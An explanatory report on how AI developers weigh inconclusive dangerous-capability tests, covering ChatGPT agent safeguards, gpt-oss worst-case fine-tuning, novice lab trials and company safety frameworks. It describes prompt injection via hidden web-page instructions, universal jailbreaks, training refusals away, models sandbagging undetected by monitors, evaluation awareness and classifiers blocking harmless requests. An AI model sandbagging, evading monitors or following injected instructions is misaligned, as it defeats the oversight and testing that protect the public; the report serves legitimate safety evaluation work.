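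Users have even less chance to prevent harm when a model acts without being asked. An agent may take a harmful action while its user is asleep, or before the user understands what it is doing. Earlier advice to limit the agent's access can reduce the damage, but terms of use will not interrupt the action. Warnings to customers also cannot prevent harmful actions during training or internal testing, when no customer is involved.

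One partial solution is to make the product stop and wait for a person. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases and emails. In tests, it did so for 91% of relevant actions, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and for 100% of financial transactions. On sensitive sites such as a bank account, a "Watch Mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. These measures still depend on the user's judgement, but they let the user decide when it matters. Confirmation requests depend on the model asking when it should, whereas the Watch Mode pause was automatic.

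### What monitoring and bans add

A company can enforce a usage policy better when it checks what its customers are doing. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI combined automated scans of conversations with reviews by people, including experts on biological threats. The company could ban someone who tried to use the agent to create such a threat, and in extreme cases might notify the police. It also tried to stop banned users from returning through other accounts.

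Banning accounts works best against a slow project. OpenAI expected that someone trying to make a biological weapon with the model's help would have to question it over weeks or months. A ban in the first week could therefore interrupt the work even if the model had already given a few harmful answers. A ban would be much less useful if a single answer were enough, such as a working attack on a piece of software, because the attacker would still have the answer after the company closed the account.

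OpenAI tested the process by running two days of traffic from its red teamers, the experts it had asked to attack the safeguards, through the enforcement system. All the red teamers active in that period were queued for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts. The result is encouraging, but the red teamers were trying to extract dangerous material as effectively as they could in a short campaign. A patient attacker who asked one ambiguous question a week would be harder to spot.

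The policy is still useful alongside the monitoring because honest customers can learn from it where the limits are. This is especially helpful in fields such as virology, where ordinary research can look suspicious.

### How OpenAI treated two risks of ChatGPT agent

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, it dealt with two of the agent's risks in different ways. One was that the agent might leak a user's data or do something the user did not want. The other was that it might help a novice make a biological weapon.

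Much of the first risk came from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or other text the agent will read. A user might ask the agent to compare hotels, and a hidden instruction on one hotel's page might direct it to send private emails to a stranger. OpenAI trained the model to ignore such instructions, added automated monitors, restricted the agent's network access and switched off ChatGPT's memory.

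These defences were incomplete. In tests without the surrounding monitors, the model ignored 99.5% of irrelevant or malicious instructions in a set of artificial web pages. It resisted only 67% of a harder kind of attack, which required it to fetch the sensitive data before passing it on. An earlier OpenAI agent had resisted 75%.

OpenAI asked users to deal with some of the remaining risk. Its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) told them to weigh the risks when deciding what information to give the agent, and to disconnect data sources they didn't need for a task. Altman likewise recommended giving agents only the minimum access a task requires, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*. A warning was reasonable here because users had a motive to protect their own data and could disconnect a mailbox with little effort. It worked less well for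 their correspondents, whose messages were in the same mailbox and who had not agreed to anything.

For biological risk, the tests gave mixed results:

- On questions about practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print, the model beat a benchmark of 63%, which marked the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates. It fell short of the experts' consensus answers, which scored 80%.
- It scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%.
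- The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.
- Outside experts thought it could help people with laboratory experience considerably. They also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI set its threshold for "High" biological capability at meaningfully helping a novice create severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High anyway. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it, even if none looked decisive alone. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that releasing the model without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune,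 2025).

The resulting safeguards did not rely on users' good intentions. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, practical help with research that could also be used for weapons. A fast classifier checked all of the agent's traffic for biological content, including users' messages, the agent's use of external tools and its final answers. It passed any such content to a slower reasoning model, which decided whether the user could safely see the response.

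When experts tried to defeat the model with difficult prompts, its training alone produced a safe response 87.9% of the time, and the other safeguards had to handle the rest. The biology classifier caught 96% of biological content in its test, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard set. About a third of what the monitor flagged in that set was harmless. The safeguards therefore restricted honest biologists in a way that a warning would not have, and OpenAI planned a programme to give vetted researchers fuller answers.

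OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards, helped people without a background in biology answer questions about two biological agents. Participants answered once with only search engines and similar resources, and once with ChatGPT agent as well. Average scores on the first set of questions were 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the second set, they were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. The study was large enough to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. It also cannot show what the model would have done without its safeguards.

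The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested early versions of OpenAI's product and found seven "universal" attacks, which are general methods for getting past the safeguards. OpenAI patched all seven before launch but accepted that people might discover others. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence, but asked how quickly the company could detect and stop malicious users in practice.

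OpenAI later treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High too, again without definitive evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices.

### What remains after the weights are public

OpenAI could watch how people used ChatGPT agent and change its filters after launch, but a developer can't do either with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Companies that host open-weight models for their own customers can add filters and ban people, but an attacker doesn't have to use their services.

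A developer can still restrict use through its licence, though some licences hardly do. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use and modify the software for almost any purpose and supplies it without a warranty. Meta attached an acceptable use policy to its Llama licences that forbids uses such as developing weapons. A large company may obey such a term because it fears a lawsuit. To enforce the term against a secretive attacker, Meta would first have to discover the misuse and find out who was responsible.

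A developer that wants to release weights therefore has to find out beforehand what people could modify the model to do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI tried to do this with the larger gpt-oss model. They point out that earlier open-weight developers often reported how reliably a model refused unsafe requests. That measures the model as released, but an attacker can train the refusals away.

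The team imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then played that role, using OpenAI's own training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and with some adjustment the model kept its general abilities.

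The released model's refusals were a poor guide to what it could do after the hostile training. On one set of long questions about making biological threats, it scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it exceeded the approximate human expert baseline of 20%.

To increase the model's biological ability, the team trained it with a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's main biology tests and lower on the others. In SecureBio's tests, it did about as well on average as o3, which OpenAI had classified as below High.

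For cyberattacks, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver finds hidden text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system or decoding something. The extra training made little difference. The model remained behind o3, and neither could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live network would have trouble making so many attempts.

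OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that even the maliciously trained model had not reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity. The company released the weights in August 2025. Less than three weeks earlier, it had launched ChatGPT agent with filters because it could not rule out High capability. This difference in evidence matters because a licence could not have replaced those filters.

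The cybersecurity training in these tests included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the tools around the model were fairly simple. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better tools, or further training on the biological documents that OpenAI had removed, might produce a more dangerous model. These limits matter more for weights than for an online service, because the old weights will still be available if someone finds a better method two years after release. The comparison also dates from the summer of 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

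The team also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before its hostile training. The team probably underestimated what the other models could do, because it did not train them in the same way. These results support OpenAI's view that the release added little risk to what was already available.

But that kind of comparison can mislead if every developer relies on it. Each new model may be only slightly more capable than the last, while the best freely available model moves steadily towards the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. The same reasoning about small steps had led OpenAI to put safeguards on ChatGPT agent a few weeks earlier.

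Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta publishes a "preparedness report" on the risks of each frontier release, open or closed. If it later releases the weights of a model it had kept closed, and this materially changes the risk, it has to update the report. Meta says it assesses risk with "maximum elicitation in mind", using the tools that would be available in the planned release.

Meta also publishes a Developer Use Guide for businesses that build products on its models. A hospital that wants to run an open-weight model safely may find the guide very useful, but an attacker can ignore it along with the licence. If a model could give a novice substantial help with a weapon, the developer would need a safeguard that still works after someone else has the weights. Refusal training did not meet this requirement at OpenAI. Filtering the training data holds up better against later tampering,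 but it has to be done before training. A developer with a finished model and an unresolved test result can still keep the weights private and offer the model through its own service.

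## Why tests leave a capability unconfirmed, and how to choose anyway

When a developer keeps a model's weights private because of an unresolved test result, more testing can help a lot. But it may not resolve the question, because a test that could prove a model dangerous often can't prove it safe. The developer usually has to choose its safeguards while some doubt remains.

### Confirming a capability and ruling it out

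One clear success can confirm a capability. If the hypothetical developer's model finds a serious unknown flaw in a well-defended system and exploits it without expert help, the model has the capability, even if many other attempts failed.

Ruling out a capability means showing with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold. A failed attempt is weak evidence for this. The model may lack the ability, but the testers may also have worded the request badly, withheld a tool it needed or stopped too early. The developer has to address these other explanations before ruling out the capability.

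Developers can make testing easier by checking for a less demanding ability that the dangerous capability requires. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, must at least be able to gather and connect published research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, treats this kind of ability as necessary for reaching the company's lower biological threshold. A model that fails such a test is probably below the threshold, but one that passes may still lack something else that the weapon-maker would need.

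Easy tests worked well while models failed them. Frontier models now pass many of these tests, and a test that could confirm the danger would have to closely resemble the dangerous task. No developer can ask volunteers to build a weapon, for example. A model can therefore pass every easy test without anyone having shown that it can do the dangerous task.

Mythos Preview was in roughly this position in April 2026. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The company found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed CB-1, but applied real-time classifiers and access controls anyway. Once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, Anthropic may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed it, because the answer matters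 less. That is reasonable, but outsiders then learn less about what the model can do.

Some of the doubt comes from the wording of the threshold. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns significant help with novel weapons that could cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and no experiment can settle how much help counts as significant. Anthropic concedes that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already give "significant help" because they make people generally more productive. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2 in the sense it intended, and expected to revise the wording.

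The developer also has to choose what to compare the model with. Anthropic measures how much a model helps relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker, so a series of small improvements still adds up.

### Tests that stand in for the real task

Most tests of dangerous capabilities use proxy tasks, which resemble the dangerous work but are safer, cheaper or easier to mark. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two examples that OpenAI reported. In OpenAI's own test, the model has to invent new methods in computational biology, which the company calls a "useful proxy" for open-ended scientific creativity. In the other, from Sequitur Research, the model plans and carries out simulated changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms.

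A simulated laboratory can leave out much of what makes a real one difficult. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. To narrow this gap, the company built 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data.

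A test of the model alone also can't show whether an inexperienced person could make use of it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) therefore tested novices working with AI. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer tasks that required programming. The participants did all of this work on a computer, so it could not show whether they would have succeeded in a laboratory.

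### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest published trial of that kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to one of two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

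The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks together modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

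This result does not rule out that AI helped. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people finished than expected. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Other measures point to some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

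Hong and colleagues conclude that the pooled result probably excludes an effect larger than 2.6-fold. This is useful evidence against a very large effect, but it may not be enough for a developer whose threshold is "meaningful" help. Whether more than doubling a novice's chance of success is meaningful is a matter of judgement.

The participants may also have got less help from the models than a determined attacker would. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more effort alone might not have helped. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

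Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, and the models they tested date from the summer of 2025. Those models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, yet they did not lead to many more novices finishing the work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that a much newer model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. Nobody can yet convert that score into the number of novices who would succeed in a laboratory.

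### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic ran several versions of Mythos Preview saved during training, including one without safeguards. The company gave the model tools, studied its failures and rewrote the prompts, then reported the highest score that any version achieved. Using the highest score is cautious when ruling out a capability, though it slightly overstates what any one version can do.

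Even a careful developer can miss something. Anthropic acknowledged that, late in its testing, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. Its slowest tests, including trials with people, used an earlier version of the model because there was no time to repeat them on the final one. Anthropic used automated tests to check that the two versions had comparable abilities. This is a sensible shortcut, but it makes the trials' relevance to the final model depend on the accuracy of the automated tests.

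Outside testers may have even less time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. Anyone who wants to misuse a released model can keep looking for better methods as long as it is available.

Refusals also lower scores. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. Its raw score is 36%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted is 60%. SecureBio reports accuracy on attempted questions, which estimates the model's ability well only if the refused questions were about as hard as the rest. To reduce this problem, SecureBio also tested versions with some or all of the biological safeguards removed.

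Leaked test questions can make a model look more capable than it is, because a model trained on the questions and answers can score well from memory and fail on a new problem of the same kind. For one biology test quoted by Turner, OpenAI avoided this by using 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. But private questions are hard to collect, so such tests tend to be small.

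Leaked test answers are a bigger problem for confirming a capability than for ruling it out, because a high score might only reflect memory. A low score is more reassuring if the model had a chance to memorise the answers and still did badly.

Sometimes a model does well on a test because it can guess the right answer from how a question is worded. SecureBio uses a revised version of its virology test that makes such shortcuts harder, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. This suggests the shortcuts removed in the new version do not explain its high score.

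A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. If a dangerous capability requires a certain skill, a saturated test of that skill can't help rule the capability out, because every new model passes. Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied more on performance trends, which it describes as noisy and backward-looking, and on subjective reports from staff who had used the model. Harder tests would help, but people would have to write them faster than models improve.

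### Models that recognise a test

All these problems can arise even if the model performs as well as it can. Bengio and colleagues report that models have increasingly learned to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. A model that recognises a test might behave more carefully than usual, or it might sandbag, meaning deliberately perform worse than it can.

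To test whether GPT-6 Astra could hide an ability, OpenAI instructed it to underperform. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring. They show that the model can hide an ability when told to, but not that it has chosen to hide one.

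The conditions for such hiding seem to be getting more common. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of it, according to the OpenAI summary quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra also did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, worried that evaluation awareness and sandbagging might have affected the scores, but still doubted that the model had reached OpenAI's highest biological threshold. A small drop could also be a real loss of ability or ordinary noise, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

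Whether a model knows it is being tested matters much less for confirming a capability, because a model that solves a difficult problem can solve it either way. But a developer who treats failure as evidence of inability needs some reason to believe that the model was trying. One way to check is to train the model directly on the task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and see whether its score jumps. This presumably makes it harder for the model to hide a capability, but it is expensive and still depends on having a good task.

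### What twenty failures prove

Suppose the hypothetical developer lets its model attack a well-defended test network 20 times, and every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, the model's true success rate could still be up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, each attempt would fail with probability 0.86, and all 20 would fail with probability 0.86²⁰, or about 5%.

After *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Sixty failures lower the limit to about 5%, and lowering it to 1% would take 299 failures in a row.

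A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. At 14% per attempt, ten attempts would give about a 78% chance of at least one success. Even at 1%, a hundred attempts would give about a 63% chance. This matters most where failed attempts set the attacker back little and go unnoticed.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the real situation. If all 20 used the same badly worded prompt, they might have failed for the same reason, and 280 more would add little information. A few different setups may be a better use of the money than many repetitions of one. OpenAI gives a similar caution about its own alignment tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

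### Alert levels below the real threshold

A test score may understate a model's ability, so a developer can set an alert level below the capability threshold and act when a model reaches it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The size of the margin should depend on how wrong the test could be and how much the model could improve before the next test.

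Suppose a developer has a set of 100 difficult hacking tasks and considers a model dangerous if it can solve 40% of them. The developer thinks outsiders with better tools might add ten percentage points to the model's success rate, and that training might add another six before the next test. A model that can solve 24% of them today might therefore reach 40% before anyone tests it again.

The developer also has to allow for chance. If the alert level is set at 17 tasks, it will catch a model with a true success rate of 24% about 96% of the time. An alert level of 17 is far below 40, even though each allowance was fairly modest.

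This margin causes false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 17% would set off the alert slightly more than half the time, even if better tools or more training would not improve it. Developers can narrow the margin by using more tasks, testing more often or improving elicitation. This extra work can be worthwhile because it avoids unnecessary restrictions.

Companies already act before they are certain. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after deciding that GPT-6 Astra "might reach" its Critical threshold. Companies can also build a margin into their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable's cybersecurity classifiers, so they block some harmless or borderline requests. It made the same choice for Claude Opus 5.5, but that model's *System Card* (2026) describes the wider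 margin as temporary while the company works to reduce false alarms.

### Comparing the measures by expected loss

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. A developer with an unresolved test result has a similar problem, and can make its choice more explicit by estimating the expected loss from each option:

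expected loss = *p* × the harm that remains + the cost of the measure

Here *p* is the probability that the dangerous capability is real. The harm that remains is the harm the developer would expect if the capability were real and the measure were in place. It should include harm to everyone, not only to the developer.

These numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of pounds. If the capability is real, an unrestricted model would cause harm of 150 before release and 1,000 after it. Warnings cost 0.5 and reduce harm after release by 2%. Technical barriers at release cost 15 and reduce harm after release by 80%. Development restrictions cost another 20 and reduce harm before release by 90%.

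| Option | Harm left before release | Harm left after release | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings alone | 150 | 980 | 0.5 | 1130*p* + 0.5 |
| Barriers at release | 150 | 200 | 15 | 350*p* + 15 |
| Barriers and development restrictions | 15 | 200 | 35 | 215*p* + 35 |

Warnings alone have the lowest expected loss when *p* is below about 1.9%, barriers when it is between about 1.9% and 14.8%, and barriers plus development restrictions when it is higher. When *p* is 5%, for example, the expected losses are 57 for warnings, 32.5 for barriers and 45.75 for barriers plus restrictions. When *p* is 30%, they are 339.5, 120 and 99.5, respectively.

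Warnings are not the best option even when *p* is low. With no measures at all, the expected loss would be 1150*p*, slightly less than with warnings whenever *p* is below 2.5%. In this example, then, the reason for a warning has to be something other than the dangerous capability, such as helping honest users avoid mistakes.

The case for development restrictions applies even if the model will never be released. They cost 20 and prevent harm of 135 if the capability is real, so they are worthwhile when *p* is above 20/135, or 14.8%. This threshold depends heavily on the invented harm of 150. If poor security made that harm ten times larger, the threshold would fall to about 1.5%.

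The 14.8% is close to the 14% from the twenty failed attempts only by coincidence. The 14% is an upper limit on how often the model would succeed at a task, while *p* is the chance that the model has reached the threshold. Estimating *p* requires judging the quality of the tests as well as their results.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous capability. Its test misses a real capability 40% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.76), or about 9.5%, and the developer should still use barriers. A better test that missed a real capability only 5% of the time would lower the probability to about 1.3%, where barriers are no longer justified. The same negative result leads to a different decision because the better test is more likely to detect the capability if it exists.

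### What the calculation leaves out

People who have seen the same tests may disagree about *p*. Suppose one adviser puts it at 1% and another at 20%. By the formula, warnings alone are best at 1% and the full set of restrictions is best at 20%. Barriers would be a reasonable compromise, because they are only about 7 units worse than the best option by either estimate. If the developer chose warnings and the second adviser was right, the expected loss would be almost 150 units higher than necessary.

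The harm figures are at least as uncertain, and an average can hide a small chance of a catastrophe. A developer might therefore also set a risk tolerance, which is the maximum acceptable probability of harm of a given severity, and reject any option that exceeds it even if the average looks good. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and every company scored below 25% on defining such a limit. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

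The formula also leaves out whether the developer can reverse its decision. A developer can add barriers to its own service when new evidence appears, but it cannot recall published weights, so it should require stronger evidence before publishing them. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that learning from accidents has helped other industries become safer but is a poor method when the first accident could be irreversible.

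The table also omits further testing. With a 20% suspicion, the best of the three options has an expected loss of 78. If the developer could run the better test before choosing, the expected loss would fall to about 61. That test would therefore be worth up to about 17 units, compared with 6 for the weaker one. These figures assume that no harm occurs during testing, so the developer would have to keep the model restricted until it had the results.

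That waiting also delays safety improvements and other benefits of the model. A hospital with a software flaw that the model could have found stays exposed for another month. The example includes only a fixed cost for each measure, but the harm from a delay grows with its length, and much of it may fall on people who have no say in the decision.

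## What company safety policies require when a threshold may have been crossed

When a test result is unclear, the developer's published safety policy usually already specifies part of the response. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve developers have published one.

Four of these policies come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The versions in force in December 2026 appear to be OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025); Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (July 2026); Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models; and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2.

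| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is suspicion enough? | To start work on safeguards, yes; at the top level, a forecast is enough to require them | Depends on the risk | It triggers a closer assessment and a response plan | Mostly needs a finding that the model "could substantially contribute" to a catastrophe |
| Do safeguards apply during development? | Some at High, all at Critical | Yes, though many are goals | Security does; barriers against misuse need not | Weight security from High; other safeguards at Critical |
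| Who decides? | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A "governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Can a competitor's conduct lower the bar? | Yes, on four conditions | Yes, for the most ambitious measures | Yes, as one factor in judging risk | The risk thresholds make no such allowance |
| Does a warning count? | Not among the listed types of safeguard | A usage policy counts if the company enforces it | Not among the examples | Only if tests show that it reduces the risk enough |

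### How much doubt is enough

OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at Critical could create a new kind of danger.

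In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

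Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviewed gpt-oss, then examines the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The group also considers how reliable the tests were, so it does not base its decision on a single score. OpenAI treats the capabilities its testers draw out of a model as a lower bound on what the model can do.

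Under the framework, if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on the matching safeguards before making a formal finding. This is useful because filters and monitoring take time to build. But starting work on a safeguard is a weaker commitment than having it in place, and "likely" is a fairly high bar. In the previous section's worked example, a 20% suspicion was enough to justify the full set of restrictions, yet few people would call a 20% chance likely.

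The rule is stricter at Critical, where OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development if it forecasts that a model will reach the threshold. The company has also acted on weaker evidence than a forecast. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company tightened controls on its model Astra that August because it could not rule out Critical capability.

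Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required the company to treat any new model as if it had crossed a capability threshold, and to apply the higher protections, unless it could show that the model was far enough below that threshold. An ambiguous result therefore had the same consequence as a positive one. The rule supported a broader public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

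The hypothetical developer's model did suspiciously well on some hacking tests and poorly on others. If the developer's policy followed Anthropic's earlier rule and had a threshold for hacking, the developer would have to apply the stronger protections until it had better evidence. Under OpenAI's wording for High, it would first have to decide whether the model was likely to cross the threshold. Anthropic's rule would also give the developer a reason to pay for good tests, since only a convincing negative result would spare it the cost of the protections. The rule's drawback is that once models pass all the easy tests, nearly every new model gets the stronger protections, including some that do not need them.

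Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, has no single rule of this kind. The response to doubt now depends on the risk:

- For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it already uses, so an unclear result on a new model changes little.
- For sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, the threshold is the point at which serious sabotage becomes plausible. Developers should then argue that it will not happen. The argument can be fairly simple at first and rest on the model's limitations, but it has to become more thorough as the risk becomes harder to rule out.
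- For automated research, Anthropic has to determine that the threshold has been met. Either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress in AI has sped up dramatically, probably because of automation.

For the last of these thresholds, Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as two years' normal progress in one year. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in "effective scaleup", which combines more computing power with more efficient methods, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. A developer could probably confirm such an acceleration only after much of it had happened, although Anthropic also counts one that it expects. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

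Google leaves a margin for uncertainty. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. Google uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to each level. Like the developer with the 17-task alert level in the previous section, it sets an alert threshold to signal when a model might reach one of these levels before the next full assessment.

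When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but Google may instead raise the alert threshold if the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk seems acceptable. This option makes sense after a false alarm, but it means that an alert commits Google to an investigation rather than to any particular restriction.

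When Google updates a model, it compares the new version with the last version that had a full assessment, not just with the previous update, so several small gains can add up to a reason for new tests. But Google requires a full assessment only if it also believes the gains could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk.

In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI research, and misalignment (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). Google can now give a model special scrutiny before it approaches a critical level, although it scales its process to the lower risk.

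Meta also has High and Critical levels, but defines them by how much a model could contribute to real-world "threat scenarios", such as a small group with little skill acquiring the ability to carry out complex chemical or biological work. A model is High if deploying it could substantially contribute to any of these scenarios, so Meta can act without proof that it would.

Meta's definition of Critical, its strictest class, includes novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods", so uncertainty about a risk can help put a model in that class. This clause applies only where deployment would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk, so it would not cover an ordinary inconclusive test for a familiar danger.

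### Before release or already during development

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises its policy as requiring safeguards for High models before deployment, and for Critical models during development as well. The full text goes slightly further for High models. OpenAI must secure their weights during development, and if a model reaches High in cybersecurity, the company also needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI explains that a model capable of hacking might get past the sandboxes and monitors the company relies on to control every other risk.

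At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not include that standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. When Astra was suspected of crossing the threshold in August 2026, OpenAI paused only the activities that did not yet meet its stricter controls.

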